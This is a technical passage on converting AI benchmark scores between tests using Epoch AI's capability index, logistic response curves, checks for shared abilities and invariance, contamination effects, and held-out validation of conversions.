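Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the curves for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose an AI model has a true score of 60% on WeirdML. The conversion takes two steps:

1. Find the capability that produces 60% on WeirdML: 145.4 + log(0.6/0.4)/0.08 ≈ 150.5.
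2. Look up the expected ARC-AGI score at that capability: σ(0.21 × (150.5 − 145.4)) ≈ 74%.

For any two logistic curves, the conversion is a straight line in the log-odds of the scores:

log[c/(1 − c)] = (α₂/α₁) log[t/(1 − t)] + α₂(D₁ − D₂).

The conversion works in both directions, so 74% on ARC-AGI converts back to 60% on WeirdML. Converting from WeirdML to ARC-AGI magnifies errors. Near 50%, a 3-point error on WeirdML becomes an error of about 8 points on ARC-AGI.

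A forecast for one AI model would also use its other scores. If its estimated capability based on those scores is 155, its expected ARC-AGI score is 88%, but the equivalent pass mark is still 74%.

### What the assumed curve adds

Fixing the shape of the curve leaves only two unknowns per benchmark, so a few AI models with different capabilities can determine a benchmark's whole curve. This allowed Ho and colleagues to use a table with four-fifths of its cells empty. In the earlier chain of three benchmarks, where the two groups of AI models overlapped on only part of the middle benchmark, logistic curves would give a conversion for every score on the first.

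The curve also predicts scores for AI models stronger than any tested. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and any benchmark's curve converts that number into an expected score. These predictions are least reliable for new, hard benchmarks. If AI models at 150 and 155 on the index scored 2% and 4% on such a benchmark, the logistic curve through these points would put its difficulty at 177. If the second score were 6%, the difficulty would be 167. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve.

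Third, the assumed curve gives the scale intervals, so an analyst can say that one gap in capability is twice another, or that progress has sped up. Nonparametric methods can't support either statement, because any increasing transformation of the trait fits the data equally well.

### What the method treats crudely

The fit uses one average score per benchmark, which for MMLU summarises about 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks and many benchmarks have no item-level results available. With only averages, the fit can't detect a wrong answer key or a group of near-duplicate items.

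Least squares also gives a score on a 30-item benchmark the same weight as a score on a 500-item one. This does less harm than the difference in length suggests, because much of the misfit doesn't come from measurement error. Suppose that AI models' special strengths typically move their true scores 7 points away from the curve. At a true score of 60%, the total error is about 11 points on 30 items and 7 points on 500. The ideal weights would therefore favour the longer benchmark by about 2.4 to 1, rather than the 17 to 1 ratio of their lengths.

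Splitting a benchmark in two changes the capability estimates, even though it adds no information. If an AI model's score on benchmark A implies a capability of 140, its score on B implies 150, and the two curves are equally steep, the fit puts the model at about 145. If the owner of B then publishes it as two equally difficult halves, B counts twice and the estimate rises to about 147. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest fitting individual questions instead. A developer whose AI models do well on B would benefit from the split without improving them.

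### How the fit held up

The fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the AI models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance, against a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to remove some noise.

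To check the shape of the curve, they replaced the logistic curve with a clipped line, which rises steadily from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and a typical error of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 0.868 and 9.7 for the clipped line. The logistic curve had a slightly better AIC, so neither shape was clearly better.

Part of the reason is that the two shapes are so similar. If a clipped line meets a logistic curve at 20% and 80%, they differ by less than 2 points in between. They are furthest apart, by 9 points, where the line reaches 0% or 100%. With typical errors of 10 points and few scores in those regions, the data can hardly tell them apart. Conversions can, as the WeirdML example shows:

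| True score on WeirdML | ARC-AGI score with logistic curves | ARC-AGI score with clipped lines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% | 76% |
| 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 97% | 100% |

Between 40% and 60% the choice of curve barely matters, but at 30% and 70% it changes the conversion by 10 points. It matters even more for intervals. With a slope of 1, a rise from 91% to 99% is a gain of 2.3 units on the logistic curve and 0.4 on the matching line. The near-equal fit is good evidence that conversions in the middle of the range don't depend on the exact curve, but it tells us nothing about conversions near the ends. It also doesn't show that all benchmarks share one shape, because both versions assume this.

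Ho and colleagues also refitted the scale to 100 random subsets of the benchmarks. The estimated pace of progress at the frontier had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend. But every refit drew on the same pool of benchmarks and used the same curve, so this range leaves out any error the benchmarks share. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimated pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, which is just outside the range.

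### The index in 2026

The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a count of 41 benchmarks, which predates the seven additions Epoch AI announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI's 2026 data has one entry for each AI model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a score of 141.8, whereas in the earlier data it had several scores, ranging from 136.2 without extended reasoning to 139.2 with the largest reasoning budget. The rise may come partly from refitting the whole scale with new data and partly from using the best score across settings on each benchmark, since picking the best of several results biases the score upward.

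Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. This yields a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, given the data and some starting assumptions. The published capability is the average of its range, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To qualify, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after rescaling for floors such as guessing. Scores vary around the curve according to a beta distribution with standard deviation

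2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, which the fit estimates from the data. This has the same form as the binomial standard error. A noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, corresponds to a test of only 25 items. Many benchmarks are much longer than that, so σ_b has to cover special strengths and differences in setup as well as measurement error.

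The change fixes part of the weighting problem, because benchmarks with noisier results now get less weight. But splitting a benchmark in half would still give it extra weight, because the statistical model treats the two halves as independent evidence about capability, even though an AI model's special strengths would affect both. For the same reason, splitting could make the intervals too narrow.

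The two AI models that fix the scale have no uncertainty intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In the frontier data, the index doesn't establish whether GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 is stronger, since GPT-5.5 Pro is at 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

These intervals are also much narrower than the uncertainty about a score on any one benchmark. Eight entries in the earlier data had index values between 138.0 and 138.6, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 36% to 73%. Epoch AI warns that the intervals around its benchmark curves apply to the expected score and that individual AI models may fall outside them.

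### The dispute over intervals

Epoch AI describes the index as linear and says that a change in the slope of its trend indicates faster or slower progress. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis disputed this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. These sizes depend on the logistic curve, and a different curve would give different sizes.

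Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue. The bigger problem is the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all depend on capability in the same way. If they don't, the data no longer determine the intervals on the common scale.

With the early data included, for example, Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, whereas many users had felt that the first jump was larger. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that the early estimates are unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of the gaps result from the assumptions and needn't match anyone's impression.

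Most replies to the essay didn't defend the intervals. One commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another pointed out that even the temperature scale involves a choice, and that scientists judge a measure by whether it predicts outcomes they care about. This is a fair defence of the index as a predictor, but it doesn't justify the intervals, because a stretched version of the index would predict time horizons equally well with a suitably curved formula. A third commenter argued that steady progress on the index and exponential growth in time horizons are the same thing in different units, which is close to Lewis's view.

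The argument weakens some claims more than others, and claims about the order of AI models mostly still hold. On a single benchmark, any rising curve puts the AI models in the same order. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad order and the general upward trend much the same, and reports a correlation of about 0.97 between index values and ranks. That correlation shows only that the values are fairly evenly spaced, and doesn't establish that the order is right. When AI models have similar index values, their order can depend on the mix of benchmarks. For example, an AI model can score 160 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 155 on the general one.

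Conversions also remain valid, within limits, because they don't depend on how the capability scale is stretched. A benchmark with an unusual response curve causes errors, but an analyst can find them by comparing converted scores with the actual scores of AI models tested on both benchmarks. If models that scored 60% on WeirdML averaged 65% on ARC-AGI instead of the predicted 74%, and measurement error couldn't explain the gap, the logistic conversion would be wrong at that point. No similar check exists for intervals, since nobody observes capability directly.

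### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

Claims about acceleration are the most vulnerable to errors in the assumed response curve. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of frontier AI models and found a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of their threshold of 2 for declaring an acceleration. Epoch AI now reports that the frontier has risen 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses a similar ratio of slopes on its own version of the scale, which includes about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

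Even if the scale is right, such ratios are noisy. When Ho and colleagues applied their procedure to simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

Lewis adds that new benchmarks could cause a spurious break. Around the time reasoning models appeared, evaluators released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which may suit those models particularly well. If benchmarks increasingly measure what the newest models do best, apparent progress speeds up. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty.

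Lewis calls this far from conclusive and lists several weaknesses. The comparison uses a simple average and an arbitrary cut-off date, and some release dates came from web searches. The older benchmarks may look less steep only because most of the AI models tested are recent and score near the ceiling on them. The new benchmarks could also really be steeper, even if the capability estimates are correct.

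The fit already corrects for steepness. If the frontier goes from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, that counts as 2.8 units of progress with a slope of 1 and 1.4 with a slope of 2. Steeper new benchmarks therefore create a false acceleration only if the fit underestimates their slopes. To remove the break that Ho and colleagues found, the new benchmarks' true slopes would have to be about twice the estimated ones. The old penalty may have contributed a little to the break by pulling slopes towards zero. The Bayesian version pulls them towards a typical slope instead, so repeating Lewis's comparison with it would be worthwhile.

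Only the few benchmarks that cover a wide range of capability could reveal an error that large. Suppose a new scale halves all distances above the level of early 2024, so that progress looks steady. Benchmarks entirely below that level keep their curves, and those entirely above it get curves that are twice as steep but still logistic. Benchmarks that span the level get curves with a bend at that point. The case for an acceleration therefore relies on these benchmarks and on the assumption that their curves have no such bend.

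WeirdML is one of them, with an expected score that takes about 35 index points to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 13 for ARC-AGI. As Lewis points out, Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in separate measures and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. The mathematics group has only one benchmark from before 2024, whose slope is 30–40% lower than those of the others. METR's time-horizon tasks combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis suspects the longer ones are better at separating strong AI models from weak ones. The measures that agree with the index may therefore share its weakness.

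WeirdML alone can't settle whether there was a jump in 2024, because it covers a narrow kind of task and its shallow slope makes a change of pace harder to see. A jump is still plausible, since reasoning models brought large gains on many tasks, but the index doesn't establish its size. Better evidence would come from running AI models from 2023 to 2026 on several more benchmarks as wide as WeirdML, in different subjects, and checking whether the log-odds of their scores bend upwards at the same date.

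## Testing whether benchmarks measure one ability in the same way for every AI model

The logistic scale and the nonparametric conversions assume that a single ability determines true scores on the two benchmarks. They also assume invariance, meaning that each benchmark has the same response curve for every group of AI models.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose that AI models from developer X always have a true score 10 points lower on benchmark B than on benchmark A, while developer Y's models have equal true scores on both. Among each developer's models, one ability determines both scores. But a true score of 70% on A converts to 60% on B for X's models and 70% for Y's, so invariance fails. Suppose instead that both developers' models scatter by 7 points around the same conversion curve, because some are better at coding and others at mathematics. The average conversion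 is then the same for both developers, but no single ability determines both scores.

Separate conversion tables for X and Y would solve the problem in the first example. No table can remove the scatter in the second, so the analyst can only report it as uncertainty.

### Looking for a second ability

One test uses residuals, the differences between observed scores and the scores that a single ability predicts. If one ability explains the scores, the residuals contain only measurement error, which should be unrelated between benchmarks. If AI models that beat the prediction on one coding benchmark also tend to beat it on another, those benchmarks share something besides the common ability.

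Removing the common ability from benchmark scores can itself create negative correlations between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to 19 AI models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90% of it. After Krakauer removed this component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this pattern as specialised abilities that the general component had masked. But the removal alone would produce an average near −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, because the component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each AI model's residuals (the scores left after removal) must sum to about zero.

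The positive correlations that remained are more informative. They were 0.59 between GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 0.53 between GSM8K and the coding benchmark HumanEval. Because they come from only 19 AI models, they are at most weak evidence of narrower abilities.

Factor analysis tests for extra abilities more directly, by comparing explicit assumptions about what lies behind the scores. Of the six structures that Hardy and colleagues fitted to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard in *AI Cartography*, they preferred the bifactor structure, in which the chance of solving an item from benchmark k is

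P(right) = σ(a₀g + a_k s_k − b).

Here σ is the logistic function, g is the AI model's general ability, and s_k is an ability specific to benchmark k, unrelated to g. The item has difficulty b, and a₀ and a_k say how strongly it depends on each ability. A single ability for all six benchmarks predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the bifactor structure. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.)

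Held-out predictions matter because flexible structures can fit almost any data. A structure with six correlated abilities, one per benchmark, reproduced the correlations between items about as well as the bifactor structure did, but its held-out predictions had an AUC of only 0.73. Flexible structures also fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the items between benchmarks.

For a conversion, the analyst mainly needs to know whether one particular pair of benchmarks shares an ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, devised a test for this:

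1. Take equal numbers of items from the two benchmarks and hide 20% of the answers.
2. Fit one ability per AI model to the remaining answers from both benchmarks.
3. Fit a separate ability for each benchmark instead.
4. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers, and repeat with ten random splits.

If separate abilities predict better than a single ability, the benchmarks probably measure different things. A tie is weaker evidence that they measure the same thing. Much of the AUC comes from separating easy items from hard ones, which both versions can do, so the difference in AUC can be tiny even when some AI models' converted scores are several points off.

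### How far one ability goes

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on a wider range of benchmarks, all created since 2023, for AI models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive, fairly similar weights to the benchmarks that mattered most. The second component was borderline significant when compared with random data. It separated agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from vision and advanced mathematics. The five AI models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

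This second component is evidence against both assumptions. It shows a second ability that varies by developer, so converting scores from an agentic benchmark to a mathematical one would tend to give results that are too high for Claude models and too low for OpenAI's. Some specialisation may also be hidden because Epoch AI filled the gaps in its table with scores from the five most similar AI models.

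The number of abilities that an analysis finds depends partly on the assumed response curves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed Open LLM Leaderboard results on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, falling to 0.48 after controlling for model size. An ordinary factor analysis with five factors found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors shared.

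Kearns then assumed logistic response curves and let size influence the abilities. Three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes this change to separating ability from size. However, a version with logistic curves in which size did not influence the abilities gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change seems to come from the curves. An analyst who finds a second factor should check whether it still appears with a different response curve before concluding that a conversion is impossible.

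The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed individual answers from 100 AI models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was for, and it found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. The reasoning ability correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro, 0.94 with BIG-Bench Hard, 0.70 with MATH and 0.67 with MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems.

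These correlations support some conversions much better than others. If reasoning were the only link between benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard would correlate at 0.97 × 0.94 ≈ 0.91, but MATH and MuSR at only 0.70 × 0.67 ≈ 0.47. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities. The AI models it analyzed all date from March 2025 or earlier.

Safety benchmarks are a clear example of benchmarks that do not all measure one ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated AI models' abilities on eight of them. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. HarmBench rewards AI models for refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on these two benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated.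 Converting scores by matching ranks would therefore turn a high score on one into a high score on the other, even though AI models that score high on one usually score low on the other.

A single scale also fails when the sample includes people. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ability can produce both patterns. A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore uses four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering benchmarks. It predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but the data alone don't determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the table's cells have scores, and repeated fits disagreed until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at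 everything. The fourth ability may partly reflect which test-takers took which benchmarks, since no frontier model has scores on the benchmarks that define it.

### Why one ability might seem to be enough

In their paper on faulty benchmark items, Hardy and colleagues suggest that language models may have something close to a single ability, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Epoch AI points out that the same scores could arise without any common ability. Developers may work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want models that are good at everything, and the scores would then rise together.

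Existing scores can hardly distinguish these explanations, but the explanations differ on when a conversion will hold. If a common ability causes the correlation, a conversion should also hold for a new AI model with an unusual training programme. If the correlation comes from developers' similar priorities, the conversion will hold only while developers keep those priorities. In that case, if a company trained an AI model for coding alone, no conversion could predict its mathematics score from its coding score.

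### Why a high correlation can hide a poor conversion

Correlations depend on how unequal the AI models are. Suppose that converted scores typically miss the true score on B by 7 points because of special strengths, and that the conversion has a slope of 1:

| AI models in the sample | Standard deviation of true scores on A | Typical conversion error | Correlation between true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
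| From tiny to frontier | 25 points | 7 points | 0.96 |
| Frontier only | 5 points | 7 points | 0.58 |

The conversion is equally inaccurate in both rows, but the error is small compared with the very large differences between AI models in the first row and larger than the differences between models in the second. If one frontier model has a true score 5 points higher than another on A, the other ranks higher on B about 31% of the time.

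*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between abilities estimated separately on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions. These estimates came from versions of AI models saved during training, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For 12 more capable AI models, the correlation between abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.80, although the editions share a format and purpose. The lower figure could reflect the narrower range of ability, the small number of questions or real differences between the editions. With only 12 AI models, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.94.

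The share of variance in the first component has the same weakness and can also sound more impressive than it is. If K benchmarks all correlate at r with one another, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time from the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. By this formula, 77% corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71, as Krakauer found. At that correlation, knowing one score reduces the uncertainty about another by only 30%. The correlation is also well below the 0.866 that Dorans suggests for a concordance, although measurement error accounts for part of the shortfall.

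Krakauer also reports that the first component's share of the variance fell to 64% among four AI models from the period when reasoning models appeared, and takes this as a sign that general ability is splitting into separate abilities. But if four AI models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component's share would be about 60% by chance, so this sample is too small to show how many abilities there are.

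Desai and colleagues also compared a broad range of AI models. Their 53 models include open ones with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They found that benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. This supports rough conversions across the whole range. The analyst has to recalculate the correlations within this year's frontier models to find out whether a conversion can separate them.

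### Comparing conversions between groups

To test invariance, the analyst can take AI models with scores on both benchmarks, estimate a separate conversion for each developer, release period or reasoning setting, and compare the conversions at the same true score. The D statistic of Dorans and Holland summarises the differences in one number, but plotting the curves is also useful because two groups' conversions may match at 50% and differ by 15 points at 80%.

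Measurement error can make the conversion between two benchmarks appear to differ between groups of AI models when it is the same. Suppose true scores on benchmarks A and B are always equal, and average 60% among older AI models and 70% among newer ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. Benchmark A has a standard error of 8.9 points, which is typical of a 30-item test. Among AI models with an observed score of 65% on A, the older ones have an average true score of about 63% and the newer ones about 67%. The newer ones will therefore average about 4 points higher on B, even though the same conversion applies to both groups. The analyst should compare conversions between true scores, or at least subtract the gap that measurement error would produce.

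Small samples cause the opposite mistake, missing real differences. If individual AI models' scores scatter around the conversion with a standard deviation of 8 points, comparing ten AI models from each of two developers gives a difference with a standard error of 3.6 points. A real gap of 5 points would usually not reach statistical significance. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 40 AI models per developer, and the BenchPress table has an average of six or seven. The analyst should report the range of differences consistent with the data, because "no significant difference" could mean anything from perfect agreement to a gap of several points.

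Comparing reasoning settings is more efficient, because the same AI model can take both benchmarks at each setting. Suppose a model scores 50% on both benchmarks with little reasoning, and other AI models show that scores on the two are normally equal. If more reasoning raises its scores to 70% on A and 55% on B, its B score is 15 points lower than the normal conversion predicts. The model's general strengths and weaknesses affect both settings, so they largely cancel out when the settings are compared. An index that keeps only the best score across settings discards this evidence.

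### Why some items have to count as comparable

As with Kolen's two years of students, a gap between two groups can come from the groups or from the benchmark. Suppose that developer Y's AI models are ahead of developer X's by 1 unit of log-odds on A, 1 on B and 2 on C. At least three explanations fit exactly:

| Explanation | Y's lead in ability | Extra advantage for Y on A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
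| C favours Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B disadvantage Y | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal ability, but every benchmark favours Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To choose between them, the analyst must assume that at least one benchmark, or some set of items, works identically for both developers. If A is that anchor, Y's lead in ability is 1, and the analyst can then test B and C against it. No test can justify the anchor itself without assuming that some other item is comparable.

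Wallin and Huang assume that most items are comparable, instead of relying on a known anchor. Their method penalises the total size of all group differences, so it favours the explanation with the smallest total, which is the first one in the table. They warn that if differences are widespread, the method may still return an answer with few exceptions, and that answer may be wrong.

Widespread contamination could cause this failure. Suppose that Y's AI models are no better than X's, but their training data included the answers to many questions from A and B. Y is then ahead by 1 on A and B and level with X on C. The total is smallest when Y is rated 1 unit more able and C is treated as unfair to Y, so the method would flag C, the only uncontaminated benchmark.

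A conversion doesn't always need an anchor. In all three explanations in the table, Y's gain relative to X is 1 unit larger on C than on A. If AI models from both developers took both benchmarks, this shows that the conversion from A to C differs between the developers. An anchor is needed to tell which benchmark causes the difference, or to build a conversion when one group took only A and the other only C.

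When a benchmark has hundreds of items, some will appear to differ between groups by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a 500-item benchmark would produce about 25 false positives. To account for this, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, simulates 5,000 datasets in which no item differs between the groups of AI models. The largest differences in these simulations set the threshold above which a difference in the real data is unlikely to be due to chance.

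### Which groups of AI models differ

Some of the best evidence on invariance comes from the practices developers use to finish their AI models. Hardy and colleagues used the bifactor structure to estimate how each practice relates to the general ability and to the six benchmark-specific abilities, controlling for the AI model's size and submitter. Tuning AI models to follow instructions was associated with a 1.82-unit increase in the ability specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, and a 1.03-unit decrease in the ability specific to MuSR. For comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05-unit increase in general ability.

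An instruction-tuned AI model and an untuned one with the same general ability would therefore have different pairs of scores on IFEval and MuSR, so no single conversion could be right for both. The decrease on MuSR was much less consistent across the samples of items than the increase on IFEval. The models are also not a random sample, so other differences between tuned and untuned models may explain part of the pattern.

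The same analysis shows that these differences matter a lot at the top of the ranking. The leaderboard's ranking and a ranking by estimated general ability had a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the AI models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth by general ability. But only one AI model from the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. A conversion based on general ability might therefore sort thousands of AI models into broad bands well but fail to identify the best few.

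The format of a benchmark can also favour some AI models. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method correlated more strongly than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. If one developer's AI models are better at giving answers in the required form, their advantage will carry over to other benchmarks that require that form and disappear on the rest.

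### How training on one benchmark breaks the conversion

Developers can raise a score by training on a benchmark's own questions, whether deliberately or because the questions are on the web pages used for training. They can also train on very similar questions. Suppose that, without such training, true scores on B are always 20 points lower than on A. Four AI models had no access to A. Four others, with the same abilities, memorised the answers to a random half of its questions, so they get those right and answer the other half as well as they otherwise would:

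| Score on A without memorising | Score on A after memorising half | Actual score on B | B score converted from the memorised result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 70% | 85% | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

A score of 80% on benchmark A now corresponds to 60% on B for an untrained AI model but 40% for a trained one. The error is largest for the weakest trained model, because it had the most wrong answers to replace. Checking the order of the four trained models would not reveal the problem, because A still ranks them correctly. Even across all eight models, the rank correlation between A and B is 0.69.

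If every AI model had memorised the same half of the benchmark's questions, a valid conversion would still exist, but it would be c(t) = 2t − 120 in percentage points instead of t − 20. A conversion can therefore go out of date when contamination spreads, even if the questions and the ranking of AI models stay the same.

Contamination is hard to distinguish from a real strength because both produce a higher score on A than the AI model's other results predict. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes factor analysis of individual items to detect the influence of leaked data and answer formats. This could work if only some items leaked, because those items would form a cluster that other abilities don't explain. It would be less useful if a whole benchmark leaked.

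A parallel item set provides a better test. If an AI model's advantage disappears on it while other AI models score about the same as before, the advantage probably came from memorisation. Kearns cites several studies in which rephrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. These results are worrying for conversions, but a drop after rephrasing can also come from sensitivity to wording. The drop matters for a conversion only if it differs between AI models with the same original score.

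### Defining the abilities in advance

An alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any scores. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability, such as reasoning or subject knowledge, a question demands. An AI model's level on an ability is then roughly the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

One argument for this approach is that factor analysis has given inconsistent results. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found a single general factor. It argues that factor analysis can reveal the structure of intelligence only if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI models may need different ones.

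Fixed rubrics would also help convert scores between benchmarks. If raters apply the same rubrics to benchmarks A and B, an AI model's levels estimated from A can predict its success on each question in B. The two benchmarks wouldn't need any AI models in common, and adding a new AI model wouldn't change the meaning of the scale.

The main objection is that the rubrics may describe the wrong demands. People and AI models find different questions hard, so a scale that seems natural to its designers may not capture what makes a question hard for a model. Ratings also can't account for contamination, because a question that has leaked into training data still appears to demand the same reasoning. In ADeLe, an AI model applies the rubrics, so its mistakes could affect many questions in the same way.

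Fixing the abilities in advance therefore doesn't remove the need to test invariance. If two developers' AI models have the same levels on every rubric but differ by 10 points on B, the rubrics omit something that matters for the conversion. Detecting this still requires actual scores on B for some AI models from each developer.

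## Checking a conversion on held-out AI models and reporting its uncertainty

If some AI models have scores on both benchmarks, an analyst can test a conversion produced by any method. The analyst hides an AI model's score on benchmark B, converts its score on benchmark A, and compares the result with the hidden score.

### How to run the test

1. Decide in advance which direction to convert, which methods to compare and which AI models to include.
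2. Set aside some of the AI models that took both benchmarks, and hide their scores on B.
3. Give the remaining AI models, the training set, the same gaps as the real problem. If the real conversion will use separate groups, delete one of the two scores of every training AI model.
4. Fit each method on the training set alone, including its measurement model and the strength of any penalty.
5. Use each test AI model's score on A to assign a probability to every possible score on B.
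6. Compare these forecasts with the hidden scores, then repeat with other test groups.

Step 3 largely determines how demanding the test is. Deleting training scores at random makes the two groups equivalent by design, so the test can't reveal selection bias. If older AI models took A and newer ones took B in the real data, the analyst should delete the older models' scores on B and the newer models' scores on A.

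Step 4 prevents information about the test AI models from leaking into the fit. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which predicts scores on left-out benchmarks, recalculates even the means and standard deviations within each training set. It also picks the best of several prediction methods by their held-out errors, and notes that the chosen method's error is therefore optimistically low. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest using test takers with both scores to choose the measurement model and penalty. An analyst who does this also gets an optimistically low error on those test takers, so the final test needs other AI models.

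Names can also leak information about hidden scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden benchmark scores from five similar AI models, its median error was 3.5 points with real names and 4.7 without them, possibly because it had memorized some of the published results.

### Measuring the errors

The average absolute error is the easiest measure to understand, but a few extreme cases can dominate an average. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports a test in which one benchmark had only two training scores, and a held-out AI model scored 15 standard deviations above their mean. One method's root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, rose to 1.41 standard deviations. Reporting the median error as well guards against such extremes. The analyst should also average the signed errors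 within bands of scores, because a conversion that is 5 points too high for weak AI models and 5 too low for strong ones can look unbiased overall.

The log score evaluates the whole forecast. For an actual score z, it is −log P(z), which is one test taker's term in the cross-entropy from the dementia-test study. If an AI model gets 18 of 30 items right, a forecast that gave 18 a probability of 12% gets a penalty of 2.1, and one that gave it 4% gets 3.2. A method that outputs a single number gives every other score a probability of zero, so its penalty is infinite if that number is wrong. Such a method therefore needs an error distribution of a sensible width, which the baseline in that study lacked.

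Interval coverage is the share of hidden scores that fall inside their stated intervals. For 80% intervals, coverage should be about 80%. Coverage means little without the intervals' width, since an interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible score. Coverage can also be right on average while being off for frontier AI models.

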